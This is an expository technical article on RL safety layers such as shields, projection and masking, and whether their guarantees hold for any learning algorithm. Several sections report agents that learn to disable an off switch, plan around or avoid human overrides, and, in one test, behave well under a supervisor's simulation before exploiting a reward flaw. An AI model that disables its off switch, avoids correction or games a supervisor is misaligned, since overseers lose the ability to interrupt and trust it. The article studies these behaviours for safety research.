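# Testing whether a safety mechanism works with any learning algorithm

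## What a safety layer does and what "works with any learner" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, drive simulated cars and keep humanoid robots on their feet. But on a physical machine or a power grid, some errors are unacceptable even once. One response is to add a safety layer, a component outside the learning algorithm that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. Developers put similar components, called guardrails, around language models to screen a model's input, its output and the software tools it calls.

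Because the layer sits outside the learner, its designers often present it as working with any learner. An early example is the shield, a safety layer computed in advance from a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) called the shield's guarantees "agnostic" to the choice of learning algorithm, "to an extent to be described precisely". That qualification matters because "works with any learner" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

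### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step the agent receives the state of its environment (for a cart, its position and speed) and picks an action (how hard to push, and which way). Back come a number, the reward, and the next state. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of future rewards, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it in the standard way, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

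$$g_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Most algorithms also learn a value function, which is an estimate of the return. The state value $v(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. An actor-critic algorithm learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. The training data consists of learning tuples, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

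Training a reinforcement learning agent involves chance, including in the initial weights of its neural networks and the random actions it takes to explore. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and two runs that differ only in seed can produce very different results. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues complain that many papers on safe reinforcement learning show a single run, which leaves room for choosing a flattering one (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance...*, 2022).

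Four learners come up again and again in this literature, and they differ in ways that matter once something alters their actions.

DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$ and takes the action with the highest estimate. After a step, it moves the estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. DQN finds that maximum by comparing actions one by one, so it needs a discrete set of actions. It is off-policy, meaning it can learn from data that a different policy produced, such as an earlier version of itself.

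*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces PPO, an on-policy algorithm. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, uses a learned value function to estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better actions more likely. Then it collects fresh data with the new policy. To keep a single batch from changing the policy too much, PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside a range around 1 (0.8 to 1.2 in the best-scoring setting). It handles both discrete and continuous actions.

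SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes it as combining an actor-critic design, reuse of old data, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied. TD3, introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), is also off-policy, but its actor is deterministic and gives one action per state. According to *HypEMBER* (2026), the critic's errors in TD3's predecessor carried over into the policy, and the value estimates gradually rose. TD3 therefore trains two critics, learns from the lower of their estimates, and updates the actor less often than the critics. In their standard forms, SAC and TD3 need continuous actions, such as a force of any size between two limits.

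### Checking and correcting an action

The notation for safety layers comes from *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022). A safety function $\varphi(s,a)$ equals 1 if the layer can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. To be safe, an action must lead only to states that satisfy the safety specification and have at least one safe action available. The function may reject a harmless action, but it must never accept a dangerous one.

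A simple example is the cart in *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Its state is a position $p$ and a velocity $v$ on a line, the action is an acceleration between −1 and 1, and the cart must keep $|p| \le 1$. The reward is highest outside that range, at $p = \pm 2$, so the agent always has an incentive to move the cart towards an edge. We measure in metres and seconds here, and assume the agent chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second. Under full braking, the cart needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so when it is moving right, its state is safe only if $p + v^2/2 \le 1$.

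Suppose the cart is at 0.4 m and moving right at 1 m/s. If it coasts, it will be at 0.5 m at the next decision, still moving at 1 m/s, with exactly the half metre it needs to stop. If it accelerates at 0.5, it will be at 0.5025 m, moving at 1.05 m/s. It will still be well inside the track, but even with full braking it will stop about five centimetres past the edge. So $\varphi$ is 1 for every acceleration from −1 to 0, and 0 for every positive one.

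Suppose the learner proposes 0.5. Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not depend on the proposal, such as full braking from a failsafe controller or a random draw from the safe range. Action projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the proposal, which here is 0 (coasting). Action masking limits the learner to safe actions before it chooses. If the possible actions are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the mask removes 0.5 and 1.

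Masking is awkward when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues map the full range of actions into the safe range, but their formulation requires both ranges to have the same centre. The cart's full range is centred on 0, but its safe range runs from −1 to 0. The largest safe range centred on 0 therefore contains only coasting. After one step of coasting, only full braking is safe, so no safe range centred on 0 exists.

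Constraint penalties change the objective instead of the actions. In the simplest version, the learner receives $r - \beta \max(h, 0)$ instead of the reward $r$, where $h = |p| - 1$ measures how far the cart is over the edge and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Other versions limit the expected cost and adjust the weight during training. The penalty has no effect until the cart goes over the edge, so it can't guarantee safety during training. The policy usually does become safer, but there is no formal guarantee after training either. The weight is also hard to choose, because a small one permits violations and a large one makes the agent too cautious.

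Penalties, however, need no model of the environment, and they can perform as well as a filter once training is over. Zhang and colleagues found that when the cart started in a state where it could no longer avoid crossing the edge, PPO with a penalty weight of 100 kept the average worst overshoot as low as their own safety layer did.

### Four claims in one phrase

When someone describes a safety layer as algorithm-agnostic, the phrase may stand for any of these:

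- Attachment: it is possible to connect the layer to any learner.
- Guarantee: whatever safety the layer provides, it provides for any learner.
- Performance: every learner still does its task well with the layer switched on.
- Independence: the finished policy does not rely on the layer, or keep pushing against it.

Whether a safety layer can be attached to a learner depends mostly on their interfaces, so even the modest claim that it can be attached to any learner has exceptions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that attaching one can take little work. The software builds a model of a small grid world, computes the risk of every action in every state, and wraps the environment so that it provides a yes-or-no mask over actions at each step. The learner still has to use the mask. DQN must apply it both when choosing an action and when taking the maximum in its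 update rule, which should include only actions that are safe in the next state. Projection needs a sensible distance between actions, which a discrete action set may not have.

A safety layer can be easy to attach to a learner and still not guarantee safety. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on the cart with an older type of filter whose model assumes the cart can change velocity instantly, ignoring its acceleration limit. With a cautious filter setting, 99.95% of episodes stayed safe, but none did when the same learner was trained with a bolder setting.

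A safety guarantee also doesn't ensure good performance. A layer that brakes the cart to a halt and holds it there, whatever the learner proposes, is safe with every learner from a safe start, but it prevents them all from doing the task. Real layers hurt performance less. With the cautious filter just mentioned, PPO got a return of about −241, compared with −219 for the best possible controller.

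The losses that vary between learners are more interesting. Projection turns proposed accelerations of 0.2 and 0.9 into coasting, and both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which proposal was closer to acceptable. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, and how much harm it does depends on how the learner computes its updates. Replacement and projection also make the executed actions differ from the ones the policy would have produced, which is a problem for on-policy learning. Krasowski and colleagues ran a benchmark on five learners in which every correction method was safe, but the methods did not perform equally well.

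Performance without independence is perhaps the most common combination. Suppose the learner proposes an unsafe action, the shield executes a safe one, and the learner credits its own proposal with the reward that follows. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can then include unsafe proposals, because the agent is not penalized for them. Markgraf and colleagues describe the result as an unsafe policy acting in a safeguarded environment. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrates this directly. In one comparison, every shielded agent earned more reward during training than the unshielded agent. When the shield was removed at execution, the policies trained without a shield clearly did better and had fewer safety violations. The policies trained behind a shield that gave no feedback about unsafe actions had failed to learn the safety constraints.

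That becomes a defect if someone later switches the layer off, or if the layer has gaps, because the policy provides no backup. Alshiekh and colleagues do not treat it as a defect, since their shield has to stay on after training anyway. Another problem is that a policy unaware of its filter can repeatedly attempt unsafe actions, triggering one override after another and making the system chatter back and forth, according to earlier work cited in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

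### Why a guarantee can hold for any learner

Of the four claims, the one about the guarantee has a real proof behind it, and a short one. It rests on these premises:

1. The run starts in a safe state.
2. The model behind $\varphi$ is correct, in the sense that whatever the real system can do next is among the things the model allows for.
3. The layer observes the state that the system is actually in.
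4. Every safe state has at least one safe action, and a safe action leads only to safe states.

Let $S_\varphi$ be the set of safe states. The system is in $S_\varphi$ at step 0 by assumption. If it is in $S_\varphi$ at step $t$, the learner may propose any action $a_t$. The layer executes $a_t$ if $\varphi(s_t, a_t) = 1$. Otherwise, it executes a safe action, which exists because $s_t$ is in $S_\varphi$. The executed action is safe in both cases, so $s_{t+1}$ is also in $S_\varphi$. By induction, the system never leaves $S_\varphi$.

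None of this depends on the learner's update rule. The proposals could come from PPO, a table of random numbers or someone trying to crash the cart. So Oh and colleagues can prove safety "for any sequence of task policies produced by any RL algorithm", which is a much stronger result than any number of experiments on particular learners could give.

Their theorem has two further parts, which require more conditions. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of a standard kind also converges behind the filter, provided that its usual side conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold there. The resulting policy, run through the filter, comes as close as one likes to the best safe policy, provided that the filter is perfect, meaning that it intervenes only when an action would leave the largest set of states from which permanent safety is possible. The safety part does not need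 that last condition. The layer that halts the cart meets the premises of the induction but is not perfect in this sense, so in the mathematics, as in practice, it can guarantee safety while performance is poor. The optimality result holds in the limit and does not bound how long a given learner takes to get there. The algorithms that Oh and colleagues list as covered, such as Q-learning with a table in place of a network, are also simpler than the deep learners people use.

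### Testing the premises

The need for a safe start is easy to overlook. When Zhang and colleagues drew 4,096 starting positions and velocities for the cart at random, 350 put the cart on the track but moving too fast to stop in time. Projection is undefined in such a state because there is no safe action to project onto. An experimenter can avoid this problem by picking only safe starts, but doing so can bias comparisons between agents. Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published studies and found that some had restricted the starting conditions only for the safe agents, which gave the ordinary agents a harder task. Once they corrected for this and two similar inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvement disappeared.

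The model can be crude as long as it is pessimistic. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve lets in at most 2 litres a second and, once open, has to stay open for three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The model doesn't need the exact inflow, but its upper bound has to be right. If the true inflow were 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres would bring the tank to 102. Once the environment does something the model rules out, such as exceeding this bound, the shield offers no protection. It then treats every action as acceptable, since it only has to work in environments that fit the model.

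Some shields deliberately allow a little risk, and the danger an agent faces can then depend on the learner, even when the shield works as designed. In one environment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and the shield allows actions whose risk of ending in the lava is at most 0.01 or 0.001. That risk is a minimum, calculated by assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action. If a learner instead takes the riskiest permitted action at every step, its total risk over an episode can exceed the threshold.

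The layer must also have access to the state. For the cart, position alone is not enough, because a cart at 0.4 m is safe at rest but cannot be kept safe at 2 m/s. Shields exist for agents that observe only part of the state, and in the tests in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), the shielded agents were the only ones that never violated the specification.

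The subtlest premise is that a safe action is available. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish the admissible set, where the system currently breaks no constraint, from a smaller control invariant set, where it can continue to break none. Read literally, their definition of the smaller set is too weak, because it requires only that some action lead from each of its states to an admissible state. For example, if the cart is at 0.9 m and moving right at 1 m/s, full braking brings it to 0.995 m, which is admissible, but the next step carries it off the track. The induction requires an action that leads back into the smaller set itself, as in the definition that Oh and colleagues use.

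### Filters learned from data

For many systems, nobody can compute $\varphi$. Oh and colleagues note that exact methods for finding the largest safe set do not scale beyond about six continuous dimensions. The simulated car in their experiments outputs 40 or 72 numbers at each step, depending on the task. Researchers usually train a neural network to estimate which states and actions are safe instead.

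Oh and colleagues tried two such filters around SAC, on two driving tasks with five seeds each. One filter uses the network's estimate directly. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline. The other filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepts the proposal only if the car reaches a known safe state, a standstill. It had no violations. Both filters contain learned parts, but the simulation checks the network's output at every step and so restores the premises. This requires a simulator that matches the environment.

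Without such a check, the induction fails at a precise point. Let $\hat\varphi$ be the learned safety function, and let $d_L(s,a)$ be how often learner $L$ proposes action $a$ in state $s$. The rate at which dangerous actions get through is

$$\Pr_{(s,a) \sim d_L}\big[\hat\varphi(s,a) = 1 \ \text{and}\ \varphi(s,a) = 0\big].$$

The filter's mistakes stay the same from one learner to the next, but $d_L$ changes, so one learner may often reach states where the filter fails while another never does. Training can also lead the agent to those states. If the reward favours moving towards the edge, as it does for the cart, the agent gets more reward where the filter has a gap near the edge, and training will lead it there. An error rate measured with PPO is an average over the states PPO visited, and it may not hold for SAC.

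Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence, all with PPO, of how much the data matter. Their filter learns from a store of past steps, some of which come from a separate backup policy that sometimes takes control of the cart. With the backup policy's data included, the cart stayed safe in 100% of episodes from safe starts. When they replaced the backup policy's episodes with ordinary filtered ones, the figure dropped to 83.87%, with a standard deviation of nearly 28 points across three seeds. When they stopped training the task policy through the filter, the figure dropped from 100% to 97.52%. They suspect that the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the store and made a good filter harder to learn.

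Freezing the finished filter and training a new agent behind it gave a more encouraging result, 99.98%. But the new agent was also trained with PPO on the same task, and it probably visited much the same states. Training SAC or TD3 behind the frozen filter would have been a stronger test.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by estimating the model of the environment from the agent's experience and updating the shield as new data arrive. An agent that stays out of a region collects no data about it, and the paper reports trade-offs between safety and exploration. A shield of this kind depends on the learner, because learners that explore differently collect different data.

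## Learners that ignore an override and learners that plan around it

A correct shield controls which actions reach the environment, whatever learner it surrounds, but learners differ in how they respond to having their actions changed. Some learn the same policy they would have learned without the shield. Others learn to avoid situations where it intervenes, or to switch it off if they can. The outcome depends largely on one term in the learner's update rule and on which action the training data records.

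### The robot in the rain

Researchers first studied this problem for human operators with a stop button. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and an operator then shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting earns. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

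Their first step was to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, and not as an event in the environment. Let $\pi$ be the learner's policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy that the operator imposes, such as standing still. $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The executed action follows

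$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it converges to the behaviour that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a related on-policy algorithm, is not. Q-learning updates towards the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa updates towards the value of the next action the agent actually takes, so it learns the value of being interrupted when the operator picks that action.

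The counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 per step indefinitely, and nobody interrupts it. It can also move to a second state that pays 1 per step, but an interruption there sends it back with no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa stays in the first state.

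Sarsa needs only a small repair. In the version that "Safely Interruptible Agents" calls Safe Sarsa, the update draws the next action from the learner's own policy, even if the operator imposed a different action. The paper leaves open whether policy-search methods, the family that includes policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, are as easy to repair.

### Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small tests for this and other safety problems, each set on a grid of cells. In the two tests described here, the learner loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

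In Off-Switch, the way to the goal passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends. Pressing a button disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 without an interruption, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. An interrupted episode runs to the limit of 100 steps and scores −100. The direct route therefore averages −29, so an agent that maximizes reward will press the button, even though the designers want it to leave the button alone.

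In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky lies on the way to the gold. Drinking it gives the agent a reward of 5 but sets its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its moves become random and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to take this effect into account and walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues trained deep learners on these grids for a million steps with 20 seeds each, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. On Off-Switch, A2C, an on-policy actor-critic algorithm, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, ignored the interruptions. A2C has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise, so on Whisky-Gold they compared standard Rainbow with a version that used Sarsa's update. Standard Rainbow drank the whisky, and the Sarsa version avoided it. Leike and colleagues attributed the contrast to the difference between on-policy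 and off-policy learning. Dropping the worst runs makes the averages look steadier than they were, but the contrast fits what Orseau and Armstrong had proved.

### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021) give a general model of the problem in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of a reinforcement learning task, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities $P_S(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function and a discount factor. To form a modified-action Markov decision process, they add $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. The two are the same when there is no safety layer.

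A shield that replaces unsafe actions fits this model. In the notation of Krasowski and colleagues, where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 for a safe action and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_r$ is the policy that supplies the replacements,

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \pi_r(a \mid s) \sum_{b:\,\varphi(s,b)=0} \pi(b \mid s).$$

The first term is the chance that the learner proposes $a$ and the shield lets it through. The second is the chance that the learner proposes something unsafe and the shield picks $a$ instead. The 2016 scheme cannot represent such a shield, because in that scheme the decision to interrupt depends on the situation and not on the proposed action. The newer model also covers worn-out motors, exploration noise, and a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before allowing it to act.

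Langlois and Everitt then compare three learners that each keep a table of action values. After every step, all three make the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,],$$

where $a$ is the executed action, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $y$ is the target. Only the target differs:

- Q-learning: $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$
- Virtual Sarsa: $y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from the learner's own policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s')$
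- Empirical Sarsa: $y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from $P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')$, so that it is the action the layer lets through

Empirical Sarsa is the ordinary algorithm, and virtual Sarsa changes it in the same way as Safe Sarsa. Without a safety layer, virtual and empirical Sarsa are identical.

The fourth learner in the comparison is an evolution strategy, which does not learn action values. It tries variations of a policy, measures the total reward of each, and shifts the policy towards the ones that score well.

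### One update worked through

Suppose a route with no rewards along it leads to a state where the learner's preferred action is worth 10. The safety layer always replaces that action with one worth 4. The discount factor is 0.9.

Q-learning's target for taking the route is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Virtual Sarsa has the same target, except when it explores. Empirical Sarsa's target is $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. If another route is worth 5, Q-learning still takes the first route, because 9 is more than 5, and gets only 3.6 because it reaches a state where the layer overrides it. Empirical Sarsa takes the route worth 5.

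The same arithmetic works for a layer that intervenes only some of the time. If it replaces the preferred action with probability $p$, empirical Sarsa's target averages

$$0.9\,[\,10(1-p) + 4p\,] = 9 - 5.4p,$$

which falls below 5 once $p$ is above about 0.74. Empirical Sarsa will therefore put up with a layer that intervenes on half its visits, but avoid one that intervenes on four out of five. This makes the intervention rate hard to interpret. A low rate at the end of training may mean that the learner now proposes safe actions, or that it has found a way to the goal where the layer never intervenes.

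### Every learner gets one task right

Langlois and Everitt modified both gridworlds and ran all four learners on each. They shrank Whisky-Gold to two rows of four cells and made the drunken moves tend away from the gold, because purely random moves reduce reward only slightly on such a small grid. In Off-Switch, they added a cell to hold the interrupted agent, so that the interruption would depend only on the current state.

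| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The designers want an agent that neither presses the button nor drinks the whisky, but every learner does one or the other. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value each state as if the agent could carry out its preferred actions there. In Off-Switch, they therefore treat pressing the button as a pointless detour. In Whisky-Gold, they treat the whisky as a free 5 points, since a drunk agent that could still walk straight to the gold would lose nothing. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learn from what actually happens after an override. They avoid the whisky because drunk agents rarely walk straight, and they press the button because held agents don't reach the goal. The model doesn't distinguish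 a supervisor's correction from damage to the agent.

The plots show 15 runs for each learner on each task, though the paper's appendix mentions only 10, all of which ended with the same behaviour. The weakest case is Virtual Sarsa on Off-Switch, where the average probability of pressing the button rose late in training and individual runs switched back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the cause was probably the learning rate, which they had fixed at 0.1 for this task because the learner learned about endless interruptions extremely slowly with a shrinking rate. Their convergence proof requires a shrinking rate, so it does not cover this experiment, which was meant to illustrate the theory.

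In a separate test, a supervisor tried out the policy in simulation before letting it act. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit a flaw in the reward afterwards.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models the same gridworlds as text, without describing the goal or the safety problem. The models had no training on the task, so none of the update rules above applies. Their average hidden safety scores on Off-Switch ranged from about −46 to 41. The highest average came from Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect and walked into it.

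In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, all four models scored close to the estimated maximum on Whisky-Gold, but that does not show that they avoided the whisky. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9, above the 44 that the safe route scores, which suggests that it often drank the whisky and reached the gold anyway.

### On-policy or off-policy is the wrong question

Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to Leike and colleagues' explanation, under which on-policy learners would adapt to overrides and off-policy learners would ignore them. It is on-policy, because its targets use actions drawn from the current policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning, which ignores overrides.

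Results with Rainbow suggest that multi-step returns can lead a Q-learning agent to avoid being modified. These returns, which Rainbow normally uses, add up the rewards from several real steps before estimating the rest. Leike and colleagues turned them off because, with three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those three steps include the drunken agent's random moves, so the modification affects the target even though the target still ends with Q-learning's maximum.

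Langlois and Everitt show that the behaviour follows from the equation a learner's values satisfy once learning is complete. For Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, $P_A$ does not appear in that equation. For empirical Sarsa, $P_A$ affects the value of later steps but not the choice of the current action. An evolution strategy maximizes the total reward a policy actually gets, so $P_A$ affects everything it optimizes.

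In a small experiment, the agent chooses once among three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the layer favours whichever options the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the best option and averaged a reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy put about 65% of its probability on the worst option, which made the layer favour the best one, and averaged 0.55. Empirical Sarsa can avoid a state where it expects an override, but unlike the evolution strategy, it can't adjust its current choice probabilities to get a better result from the layer.

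The same experiment included REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. It split its probability almost evenly between the two better options and averaged −0.54, the worst result. Langlois and Everitt say that REINFORCE behaves differently from the other learners and leave the explanation to future work. The missing explanation is a serious gap for anyone applying the theory to safety layers today, because PPO is also a policy-gradient algorithm.

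They also use causal diagrams to describe which learners have an incentive to avoid overrides. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), including Everitt, later redrew the diagram in *Discovering Agents* because the original could give the impression that the agent observes the modification before it chooses. They also question how far such diagrams can be trusted, since two readings of the same graph can lead to opposite conclusions. The algebra of the update rules and the experiments do not depend on the diagrams.

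### Actions that a strict shield never allows

The convergence proofs require the environment to receive every action in every state infinitely often. Occasional random exploration usually meets this requirement in an ordinary task, but it may not behind a safety layer, because the layer determines which actions reach the environment.

Orseau and Armstrong get around the problem by letting some interruptions fail. On the $n$-th visit to a state, the agent explores with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$, and an interruption takes effect with probability at most $1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. If there are $m$ actions, each one gets through with probability at least

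$$\frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}.$$

The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so every action keeps recurring. But if both constants are 1, an interruption still has a one in ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit. That failure rate may be tolerable for an operator who wants to move a robot out of the rain, but it is too high for a shield that has to prevent every crash.

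A strict shield never lets an unsafe action through, so the table entry for that action keeps its initial value. In the worked example, suppose the shield has blocked the action worth 10 from the first step, so Q-learning can't learn its value. If the action's entry starts at 0, the highest value in that state is the 4 for the substitute, the target is 3.6, and Q-learning takes the other route, as empirical Sarsa does. If the entry starts at 20, the target is 18, and Q-learning keeps returning to a state where the shield overrides it.

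The result that Q-learning ignores overrides does not carry over to a strict shield, where the learner's behavior can depend on an arbitrary starting value. In a deep learner such as DQN, the network extrapolates the value of a blocked action from the actions it has seen. Leaving blocked actions out of the maximum solves this problem and always gives 3.6, but the learner then plans around the shield.

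Empirical Sarsa's equation may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one decision and a discount factor of 0.9. Option 1 is worth 2 and option 2 is worth −2. Option 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the policy picks option 3 with certainty, the layer changes the choice to option 2. As long as the probability of picking option 3 is below 1, option 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the learner should always pick it. Once it does, the layer changes its choice to option 2, option 3 is worth only −0.8, and the learner should switch to option 1. No policy is stable, and the convergence theorem does not apply.

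### Recording the proposed action

All the update rules above credit the outcome to the executed action. If the learner instead credits the action it proposed, the override becomes part of the environment.

Suppose the learner and the layer in the worked example stay the same and only the record changes. The learner proposes its preferred action, the layer executes the substitute, and the learner records that its preferred action led to an outcome worth 4. After enough repetitions, the entry for the preferred action also becomes 4. If no other action in that state is worth more, Q-learning's target drops from 9 to 3.6, and the learner takes the route worth 5.

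Krasowski and colleagues write down the environment that such a learner faces:

$$T_\varphi(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ T_r(s,s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$T$ gives the original transition probabilities, and $T_r$ gives the average result of the replacement actions. The reward function changes in the same way. To the learner, this is an ordinary task in which every unsafe proposal has the same effect as a safe action.

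That also removes the difficulty with exploration. The learner can propose an unsafe action any number of times, and each proposal counts as a try even though the environment never receives it. Oh and colleagues use this construction, which they call a filtered process, to prove that convergence results still hold when a learner trains behind a filter. However, Q-learning no longer ignores overrides. Its values are correct only while the filter is on, which is one way a policy can come to depend on the filter.

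Leike and colleagues had to alter their implementation of Rainbow for this reason. When the interruption in Off-Switch held the agent in place, the agent proposed to move left but the environment executed a move up. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only if it learned from the executed move up rather than the proposed move left. A developer who attached the same layer to an unaltered Rainbow could have found that it did not ignore the interruptions, and blamed the algorithm.

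The designer can also choose deliberately which action the learner records. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would get both gridworlds right if it recorded the executed action for the off switch and the proposed action for the whisky. The designer would have to decide, for every kind of modification, whether the learner should take it into account. The method also works only if the layer reacts to what the policy does in the current state, so it can't handle a supervisor who inspects how the policy would behave in other states.

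Planning around a shield is usually sensible if the shield stays on permanently, because the route worth 5 is better than one that ends in an override and is worth 3.6. Planning around a human operator's override is dangerous, because the best way to avoid it may be to disable the button. The same choice between ignoring an override and planning around it arises whenever a deep learner stores a learning tuple.

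A policy can learn to avoid an override just because the training data marks the override as the end of an episode. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could halt a policy with an emergency stop. When the training data recorded the stop as a true end of the episode, the policy learned to avoid interventions even though the reward for the interventions themselves was set to zero. It did so because it could collect no further reward after a stop, and its success rate collapsed.

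Overrides can also do harm after training, when no update rule is running. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended the modified-action process to simulated drones that see only part of the surrounding traffic and rely on a learned memory of earlier observations. During an override, the memory keeps updating on a flight path the policy did not choose. The risk of collision was higher when the policy took back control. The best of three redesigned networks, which also received information about the interruption, had 74% fewer collisions after an override than the standard network and performed just as well without interruptions.

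## Corrected actions tested on five learning algorithms

A simple way to test whether a safety layer works with any learner is to put the same layer around several learners and compare the results. Krasowski and colleagues did this with TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete, which they counted as five algorithms. Every protected run stayed safe, as the induction argument predicts, and action replacement earned the most reward on average. The results behind that average differed widely between learners, though, and other studies explain some of the differences.

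### One safe set for every learner

The benchmark has two tasks. In one, the learner must apply torque to hold a pendulum upright. In the other, it must keep a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, hovering at a fixed point. The drone moves only in a vertical plane, so six numbers describe its state: its position and speed in two directions, its tilt, and how fast the tilt is changing. The learner controls the thrust and the tilt, while random disturbances of limited size push the drone.

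Safety layers are hard to compare if each uses a different definition of safe. Krasowski and colleagues therefore computed one control invariant set for each task, within which the system can stay safe however the disturbance varies. Replacement, projection and masking all checked actions against this set, so they differed only in how they kept unsafe actions from reaching the system. The main version of replacement drew a safe action at random, and a variant took one from a failsafe controller. Each combination ran with ten seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone.

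Averaged over the five learners, replacement earned more reward on the drone than projection or masking, and changed fewer actions than projection. The intervention rates for projection and replacement count the steps on which the safety layer changed an action. The rate for masking measures how large the range of safe actions was during an episode, relative to its size at the hovering point, so it is not comparable with the other two.

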